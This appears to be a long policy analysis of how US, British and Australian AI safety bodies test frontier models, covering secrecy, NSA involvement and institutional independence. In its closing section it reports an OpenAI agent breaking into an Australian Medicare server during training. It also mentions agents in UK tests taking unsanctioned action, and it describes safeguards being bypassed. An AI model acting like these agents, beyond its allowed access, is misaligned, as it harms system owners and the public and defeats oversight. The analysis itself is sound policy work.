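The institute depended on the companies for access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let NIST see their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. The number of published reports is therefore a poor guide to how many models the institute tested. It did publish results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it tested with its British counterpart before their release.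 UK AISI dates the o1 report to December 18, 2024, four weeks after TRAINS began, so working with the NSA had not stopped the institute from publishing at that stage.

### The renaming and the new mandate

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since changed its name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current mandate. The staff lead "unclassified evaluations" of commercial AI that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They also search rival countries' models for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) and track America's standing in the international competition. They help to resist foreign regulations that would burden American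 technology companies.

CAISI's job of defending American companies against foreign regulators gives it a mild version of the old Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. CAISI does not pay for AI development the way the commission paid for reactors, but it has some reason, unrelated to the military, to be franker about Chinese models than about American ones.

Since NIST's AI center was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), most of the assessments of particular models on NIST's list of publications have been of Chinese models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. It also had testing agreements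 with American companies. Microsoft wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it would work with the American and British governments on better ways to evaluate AI.

Some of CAISI's other work was plainly civilian. It wrote guidance on the statistics of AI testing and on monitoring AI systems after release. It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase.

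### Executive Order 14409

The order followed a scare that began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that attack a computer through a flaw in its software) from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The government was less well prepared. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants to build up CAISI, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, CISA, which is responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure,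 still had no access to the model.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. The table shows how the order divides the work.

| Task | Who carries it out | Part left to the Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain a classified test of models' hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | advice, through NIST |
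| Decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | NSA director | none named |
| Design a voluntary scheme for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | advice, through NIST |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, after consulting the NSA and CISA | none named |

Before deciding, the NSA director must consult the national cyber director, who advises the president on computer security, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not have to follow their advice. The order does not define a covered frontier model beyond the idea of a threshold on the classified test, and the officials had until August 1 to work out a definition. The order does not name CAISI, nor does it abolish the centre or forbid it to test models or publish results.

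While a model is still in development, a company can ask the government whether it meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days, under agreed protections for its secrets, before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together. They might include a power company or a bank that wants to repair its software before criminals get a similar tool. General release would normally come later, so officials could see a model well over a month before the public does. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defending themselves, including covered models where appropriate.

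Thirty days is probably long enough for standard tests. CAISI later finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, 22 days after the model's release. In another case, it published preliminary results with the British institute after a week, though the testers ran only a selection of cyber tests. A month leaves less time to investigate something unexpected, and the company can offer fewer than 30 days. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window.

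The order lets the NSA evaluate frontier models but not delay their release, even if testers find something alarming. One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service says dangerous models could go undetected if developers refuse to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. The order also provided no funding, and the Treasury had made no specific request for funds for the clearinghouse.

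### The memorandum and the restrictions on Anthropic's models

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. It directs officials to "make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals" and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, controllable and lawful. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, the Defense and Energy Departments and the director of national intelligence are to help companies secure their data centres and technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, this help could include joint testing.

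Within one week, the NSA became responsible for judging frontier models and the security agencies became obliged to use more of them. This resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's double role, but the conflict is less direct. The NSA director's decision to call a model "covered" is a finding about how well it can hack, not a certification that it is safe to use. The label also gives the government early access, so the NSA may be tempted to apply it too often rather than too rarely.

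A different conflict seems more likely, because the agencies are to assess how models could serve in both offensive and defensive cyber operations. If testing reveals a useful method of attack, an agency might prefer to keep it secret, even when a public warning would protect hospitals and banks. No critic quoted here alleges that the NSA has done this with a frontier model.

In mid-June the administration also showed that its approach was not wholly voluntary. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on GLM-5.2, the government allowed only citizens to access two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service says the government was "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The two accounts differ on whether the government ordered the suspension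 or Anthropic suspended access in response to an order. Either way, the suspension came before the voluntary scheme existed. The clause against licensing did not prevent it, because that clause limits only what one section of the administration's order authorises, not the government's other powers.

The restriction may affect whether companies volunteer for testing. A developer might fear that an alarming result would lead to a ban, or it might decide that it's better to have cooperated because the government will act anyway. The case is a poor guide to how other companies would be treated, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose".

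### The halt to public reports

The Wall Street Journal first reported on June 9, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the new order. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's report.

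Some administration officials disagreed with the order because they thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, so the halt may have been as much about rivalry between departments as about any principle of secrecy. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

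On June 26 Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's director of science and technology policy, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd did not object to the NSA's new role. He praised the agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. In his view, open findings help outside researchers and AI companies, and CAISI had used its reports to warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He also wrote that the order let the NSA director decide when to share assessments with researchers. The order's text is vaguer, calling for sharing "as appropriate" and clearly giving the director only the decision about covered models.

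The early-access scheme then became secret too, at least for a time. The White House finalised it in August, but CBS News reported on September 10 that the administration had not released it. The national security argument for secrecy is weaker here than for the classified test the order requires. Publishing the test questions would spoil the test, but the scheme is a set of rules about who hands over what, and when. Outsiders who can't read the rules can't tell whether a company or an agency is following them.

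### Reports return, but only on Chinese models

CAISI published its next model report on July 17, less than six weeks after news of the halt. It covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. On July 23, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. A report on GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai, followed on September 17.

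*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, was therefore too sweeping when it reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But all three model assessments on NIST's list since June are of Chinese models, with American models included mainly for comparison. The newest items on the list, as of early December, are guidance, including a set of practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI, and a draft on how to measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives somebody attempting a task. The draft is open for public comment until February 2027.

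NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what such a report can reveal. In one test, the model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. It scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never gained full control of a target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten tries. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and two models had finished it in six and seven tries out of ten. The testers pointed out that the network had no active defenders and a deliberately planted way in.

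The public can still learn roughly how good the best American models are at hacking. The testers measured these models' full ability with the companies' safeguards switched off, so the text doesn't show how well those safeguards work, which is probably what a hospital or a bank would most want to know. It does report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks.

### Does classified testing make people safer?

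Some test results are dangerous to publish. For example, criminals could immediately use a sentence that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. The Kimi K3 report contains no such results. An attacker could learn from its scores and test descriptions which model to download, but not how to break into anything.

Even that can help a criminal, and the choice of what to publish is hard to reconcile with worries about misuse. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says that the model's safeguards allow it to help build exploits, and that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway. A criminal can act on this at once, and Z.ai cannot recall copies already downloaded. When testers find a similar weakness in a closed American model, the developer can repair it or ban the user. Judged only by the risk of helping attackers, reports on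 American models would be safer to publish, at least after a repair. Competition with China explains the choice better, though the companies' wish to protect unreleased products may also play a part.

Secrecy also prevents developers from training a model to do well on the test questions, so a classified test may measure real ability better than a public one. But testers can hide the questions and publish the scores without classifying anything, as examination boards do. CAISI already uses some private tests.

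Expertise is a better reason for involving the NSA. Its staff attack and defend computer networks, and they know about foreign governments' methods that Commerce officials may never see. A civilian team could easily underestimate how dangerous a model is because it did not recognise a technique that a hostile state would find valuable. However, the NSA had been a member of TRAINS since 2024, so CAISI could already draw on this knowledge. The order gave the NSA the authority to decide, and perhaps a stronger reason to assign its best people. It also gave CISA a formal place in the process, which is a real improvement if CISA had no access to Mythos for weeks.

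The order may also create a new danger. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models in one place. The NSA is probably better than most agencies at protecting these details, but the scheme also involves the Treasury and CISA.

How long secrecy remains useful depends on how fast other developers catch up. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at hacking as an American model from February. By September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived", five months after Anthropic announced it. On these figures, hiding what a leading American model can do gives defenders about four or five months. The 10,000 flaws found with Mythos show that this time is valuable, but it supports publishing a report after a delay rather than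 never publishing one.

### What the public and Congress lose

Without government reports on American models, buyers and researchers have to rely more on what the companies publish about themselves and one another. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI had found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Fasano and colleagues may well be right, but they work for Anthropic and were comparing its product with a competitor's. A government tester could settle the question for people who don't want to take a company's word for it, but only if it publishes results for both companies' models.

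Congress faces a related difficulty, because its members can't use what they hear in classified briefings in a public debate, and many of their staff have no clearance. In August members began to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing. The Congressional Research Service listed several basic points that the order leaves unclear, including what a covered frontier model is, which organisation would do the technical work and where the money would come from. An unpublished scheme and a classified test don't help answer those questions. The safety board's weekly reports on the nuclear weapons plants show that more openness is possible.

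The new system's most serious gap is that it tests only for "advanced cyber capabilities". The test became narrower when the decision moved to a defence agency, whereas supporters of a wide remit usually expect defence to add risks to a safety body's list. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, however good the NSA's testers were. The halt to CAISI's reports came amid concern about biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, yet the order sets up no test for biological risks. IFP expects further surprises in fields including biology, robotics and AI that automates AI research.

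CAISI still covers biology and chemistry. It reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. But its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration has relied mainly on AI companies to prevent AI agents from escaping their makers' control. In September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. According to ABC News, his administration had not said by November how it would check that they were complying.

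### How much of this did the transfer cause?

The order cannot have caused several of CAISI's troubles, because they began before it. CAISI's small budget dates from the Biden administration. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department took details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation. These were political decisions about a civilian body, and a fully civilian system would have been just as exposed to them.

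The order itself lets the NSA director pick the covered models, makes the main cyber test classified, and gives Commerce an advisory role. Those changes would remain under a president friendlier to CAISI until somebody amended the order. The order also set the narrow focus on hacking, but that focus did not require putting the NSA in charge. The president could have given CAISI an equally narrow test, or told the NSA to work with biologists.

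The cause of the halt to the reports is harder to identify. Officials linked it to implementing the order, and without the order they might have had no reason to halt them. But the order's text did not require it, and the reports on Chinese models show that a classified system can operate alongside public reports. CAISI had worked with the NSA through TRAINS for a year and a half while still publishing. UK AISI, which also works with its country's defence scientists, has kept publishing, including an account of an incident in which agents in its own tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Contact with defence agencies therefore does not seem to be enough to stop a safety body from publishing, since CAISI stopped only when people with power over it told it to.

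Since the summer that power has moved closer to the president. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported in July that Fall, who had replaced Burns, had resigned. His departure may have been related to the order, the politics or neither. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In the autumn Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that on October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* lists its four leaders as the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, the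 chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel director. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both may be right, since an office can gain influence while losing independence. The arrangement does not involve the NSA, so the White House is probably a greater threat to the centre's independence at present than the military is.

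A later administration might show whether politics or the classified system did more to stop CAISI publishing on American models. If CAISI began publishing on them again while the NSA kept its powers, politics would have been the main reason. If the reports stayed secret even under officials who liked CAISI, the classified system would be the likelier explanation.

The centre also lacks the legal protection that helped the Coast Guard when it joined the Department of Homeland Security. A commerce secretary re-established it in its present form, and another could reorganise it again. On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish.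 Congress would also have to require publication and specify who may withhold a result, and for how long, to keep the centre's reports public.

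## Britain's AI Security Institute: from safety to security, and into the Cabinet Office

Since early 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has taken a new name, worked more closely with defence scientists and moved into the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister. Unlike its American counterpart, it still publishes alarming results about American models. The Alan Turing Institute, another British research body, fared much worse when a minister told it to shift towards defence.

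### The new name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change on February 14, 2025, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He added that its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He also argued that businesses would use AI only if they trusted it, so work on security would help the economy grow. The institute's tests gave some support to his case for security work. In 2024, AI models matched people with doctorates for the first time on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and testers got past the safeguards of every model they tried.

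The timing probably mattered too. That same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. The Trump administration would have found it easier to work with an institute that did not work on bias or speech, though Kyle did not give this as a reason.

The table compares the tests planned in the institute's founding paper with its work after the renaming.

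| Risk | Founding paper, 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons and cyberattacks | to be tested | tested, with help from defence and cyber specialists |
| Loss of human control | to be tested | still studied |
| Safeguards that fail under attack | to be tested | still tested |
| Manipulation of users | to be tested | absent from Kyle's speech, but still studied |
| Biased outputs | to be tested | left to other government programmes |
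| Fraud and child sexual abuse | no separate team | a new criminal misuse team |

Bias was the only risk that Kyle clearly dropped. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, he told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department would deal with it elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports ways of reducing discrimination. Seventeen months later, a new government broke up that department. The fact sheet on the break-up covers AISI's move but mentions neither programme. Another ministry may well have taken them on, but a safety body that gives up a risk because another body covers it depends on that other body surviving.

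The Center for AI Policy's complaint that a "security" body would neglect accidents was partly right. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the government had understood AI safety as preventing harm "whether accidental or deliberate". Kyle kept one large class of accident in the remit, the loss of control of advanced AI, which he said would be catastrophic and had to be avoided at all costs. Everyday accidents, such as a hospital tool misreading scans, fit the new name less well.

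### Defence scientists and the criminal misuse team

Kyle gave AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) the task of assessing what frontier models can do in dual-use science. If a model gives instructions for making a toxic compound, it takes a chemist who has worked with such compounds, rather than a computer scientist, to tell whether the steps would work and whether they reveal more than a textbook would. Dstl employs such chemists at Porton Down, Britain's centre for defence against chemical and biological weapons.

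So expertise goes mostly from the military to the civilian testers. In his announcement, Kyle did not ask AISI to check the AI that the armed forces use, for which the Ministry of Defence has its own rules. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between government and universities.

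The criminal misuse team's work is very close to immediate public safety. The team works with the Home office, the interior ministry, on crimes that people commit with AI. Kyle described thieves who had used live deepfakes on a video call to impersonate bank officials and steal $25 million, and said that reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material had quadrupled in a year. The government was planning to ban the possession of AI tools optimised to make such images, and the team was to look for other ways to stop abusers.

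Heidy Khlaaf gave her warning about superficial checks in the AI Now Institute's statement on the renaming. She saw the Dstl partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier models for defence, just as several AI companies were announcing defence deals. She also warned that an adversary might extract sensitive data used to train a military version of a model, and welcomed the idea that AISI might investigate such dangers.

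Khlaaf's fear that superficial checks would give military systems a false pass assumes that AISI would assess those systems, but the partnership, as Kyle announced it, did not include that task. Her other demand, that evaluators be insulated from partnerships with industry, is harder to answer. Kyle said that the institute's work was "rooted" in its partnerships with leading AI companies. It needs their goodwill to get access to their models, whether or not it works with defence scientists.

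### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a research charity rather than a safety body. Universities and a government research council founded it in 2015, and by 2025 it had organised its work around health, the environment, and defence and security. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to its chair, Doug Gurr, asking the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" at its core, and suggesting that its leadership should reflect the new focus. The institute depended heavily on a five-year, £100 million government grant awarded in 2024. Kyle said it should keep the money it needed to carry out reforms, but that the government might review the longer-term arrangement in 2026.

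The institute agreed to do more defence work and to continue some research on health and the environment where other funders were interested. About 50 people, roughly a tenth of the staff, learned that their jobs were at risk. Projects under threat included work on online safety, housing and health inequality. In August a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission and warned that the institute could collapse if the government withdrew its funding. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September.

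The institute was in trouble before Kyle wrote, which complicates what looks like the clearest British example of defence crowding out civilian research. More than 90 staff had signed a letter in late 2024 saying they had lost confidence in its leaders. A restructuring that would close many projects was also under way, so some of the civilian work would have ended anyway. Kyle's letter told the institute which of its existing subjects should come first, rather than just adding a task, and hinted that its funding could be at risk if it disagreed. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, he raised the reward for one task and put the whole salary at risk.

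The institute had worked with defence and intelligence agencies for years, and that work alone had not displaced its health and environment programmes. A safety body with one large funder should probably worry more about a minister's power to reorder its priorities by letter than about a few shared projects with a defence laboratory.

### Did AISI's own work narrow?

AISI did better on money and staff. In May 2024 the government said that the institute had just over 30 technical staff in London. In October 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told an audience at Imperial College London that it had "over a hundred" technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The two figures may cover different groups of staff, but that wouldn't explain such a large increase. Defence work is less likely to displace public work in an organisation that has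 roughly tripled in size.

Its budget is harder to follow. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget added a total of £500 million for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. These totals don't show how much goes to testing, or how much of the testing concerns weapons, crime or accidents. To check for dilution, outsiders would need figures for each task, like those GAO had for the Coast Guard.

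Its research offers better evidence that the institute's interests extend beyond hacking and weapons. The research agenda it published in May 2025, three months after the renaming, included "human influence" and "societal resilience" alongside cyberattacks, dangerous science and crime. That December, Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, several of them from AISI, published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* in *Science*. They had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 AI models about political issues, and measured whether the conversations changed their opinions. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, included survey results on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support.

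The institute lost bias as a subject because a minister removed it, but it kept most of its other work as it grew. That narrowing matters to anyone who worries about discrimination, but it wasn't dilution, because no new defence task took staff away from studying bias. However, the persuasion study is only one publication, and research published in 2025 may have started before the name change. A fall in such work over the next few years would be stronger evidence of a change in the institute's range.

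### Into the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised the government within weeks. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on July 22, announced that the science department's functions would go to other ministries. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government, took over AISI, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI. A new AI Taskforce, in an office serving the prime minister and cabinet, would "drive the Government's overall strategy on AI" and find ways to use AI for growth.

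The move put AISI in the Cabinet Office, not under defence. AISI, which tests AI, now shares a department with the people whose job is to spread it through the civil service, and the stated reason for the transfer was to speed up that spread. This resembles the Atomic Energy Commission more than the Dstl partnership does. If AISI found that a popular model leaks confidential documents, that would be awkward for colleagues who had just bought it for 50,000 officials. But the conflict is not new, because the old science department also promoted AI. AISI also doesn't license anything, so its findings can embarrass the adoption programme but can't delay it.

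Dr Jade Leung, the institute's Vice-Chair, also became security adviser to the Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her two posts give the institute's testers a say in the government's AI strategy, which they might not have had from a smaller ministry. But she also now helps to shape policies that the institute's findings could call into question.

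Narayan set out the government's approach on October 12. He said that Burnham had given him a cabinet seat because AI was important. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and gave AISI a large part in developing technical standards for other countries to discuss. The government was to publish a first list of areas for progress that afternoon. He compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because its earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little with nobody to enforce them. The first four inspectors had thousands of mills to cover. The comparison is a good argument for building expertise inside the state, but it overstates AISI's powers, because the factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent.

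Burnham gave AISI more work at the end of November. He offered its help to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations, and said it would publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Each of these jobs is reasonable, but together they give roughly a hundred experts diplomatic and advisory roles on top of their testing. That is much closer than the Dstl partnership to the "catch-all" responsibility that Araujo and colleagues warned against in 2024.

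Relations between the institute and Parliament may already have been strained. In July the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI and work. The committee's chair later complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute hadn't confirmed the request until September and had then proposed a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote. The reorganisation happened in the same weeks, so disorder may simply have caused the delay. Still, the episode shows that moving a safety body closer to the prime minister doesn't automatically make it more answerable to Parliament.

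### What the institute still publishes

In Munich, Kyle had suggested that some of the institute's work would become secret. He told it to test models from any country, open or closed, and said "we can't discuss these results publicly", though the government would share them with allies. If AISI had applied this strictly, the public would now know very little about its findings.

The institute has published a good deal, including *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* on December 1, 2026. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can safely stage attacks. This one imitated a company with hardened defences, and the testers had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra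 was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

The testers also reported that the attack was easier because they had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake had given the models more initial access than intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into, but the test does not measure how much harder. But AISI named two leading American models, described what they could do and admitted its own error while working with Dstl and the National Cyber Security Centre.

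The day before, the institute had published a letter from its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The letter, dated November 29, discussed the possibility that AI systems will soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" as companies use AI to build their next models. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

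The letter's subject is loss of control, which goes well beyond weapons and crime and was the least military item in the 2023 founding paper. It was still a concern after 21 months under a "security" label. Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of senior MPs on November 30 and called the situation a "dangerous tipping point".

Neither publication shows that AISI could release a finding its superiors disliked. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, which supported his plans for the G20. The cyber test results were consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models for hacking ability, so the company had little cause to object. It would be harder to publish a report that an AI system chosen for the civil service was unsafe, or that a company had rated its model too generously. AISI has no legal right to publish, so it would have to rely on the good sense of the people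 above it.

### The Commons report on AI safety

*Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026 by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, examined the institute's lack of powers more closely. The committee, which has 11 members from three parties, called AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that the institute "is not a regulator" and that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. Cooperation from companies does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident. It also does not oblige a company to act if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

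This weakness dates back to at least 2024, when Computer Weekly reported that another Commons committee was concerned about reports that AISI had been unable to test some models before their release, although the companies had agreed to this at Bletchley Park. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release and with bringing talented people into government on lower salaries than companies pay. But they think its way of working is under threat because it depends on early access that AISI cannot compel. Closer ties with defence have not solved this problem, because although Dstl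 can help to interpret tests, it cannot make a Californian company hand over a model.

The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No law gives public testers access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' claims about safety.
4. Controls are too weak on how companies train and contain models, and on how they use them internally before release.
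5. Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Companies do not have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks the power to restrict or stop the use of a model.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse, such as those of open-weight models.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

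The second gap would be the easiest to close without changing AISI's role. A law could require developers to give AISI their models but otherwise leave it as an adviser, much as the American nuclear weapons safety board can demand documents but can't issue orders. Closing the seventh gap would need a regulator, either AISI or another body. AISI might then lose some of the informal trust that makes engineers willing to talk to it, though that trust is worth less if companies are already withholding models.

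For wider reform, the committee proposed combining targeted laws, a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Pressure also came from the chair of the science committee. In a letter that UK Parliament published, the chair asked Narayan in September whether voluntary commitments were still enough, following an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

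The committee's summary and the ten gaps it identifies don't mention military AI, and none of the report's six chapters is about defence. The report discusses national security only in terms of threats. Its opening chapter cites the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on the interest of "rogue actors" in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. Parliament's structure probably explains part of the omission, because this committee scrutinises the business department and a separate one scrutinises the Ministry of Defence. AISI has belonged to neither department since July.

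Closing the gaps would still affect the armed forces, because a developer that had to report incidents and produce evidence of safety would have to do so for a model it sells to the army as well as to hospitals, unless Parliament exempted the military version. The duties would not cover how soldiers use the model, or systems that the defence ministry builds for itself. Even on the civilian side, the government has been slow to bind itself. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks within 24 hours. After a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry in November, which Burnham said AI had probably enabled, the government promised an amendment that commits it only to review whether its own services should come under the same rules.

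## Australia's planned AI safety regulator: a remit built around public incidents

Australia's government plans a regulator that could punish frontier AI developers, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website in June 2026. It has also promised to make incident reports compulsory, which a British parliamentary committee could only ask for. The regulator's planned remit is built closely around the break-in, so it is a useful test of the case for concentrating on immediate dangers to the public. The government does not intend to introduce the law until 2027, so only the design can be judged for now.

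### The breach of the Medicare portal

The government agency Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's universal healthcare system, through an online portal. On June 18 (early on June 19 in Canberra), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of the company's internal training and evaluation. It lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then turned to the Medicare portal.

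OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, deleted anything or left itself a way back in.

The direct harm was small. Richard Marles, the defence minister and deputy prime minister, was acting prime minister when the news came out. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), he said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and that the system had "not been in any way compromised". The second claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, because most security engineers would call a server compromised once an outsider can run commands and write files on it.

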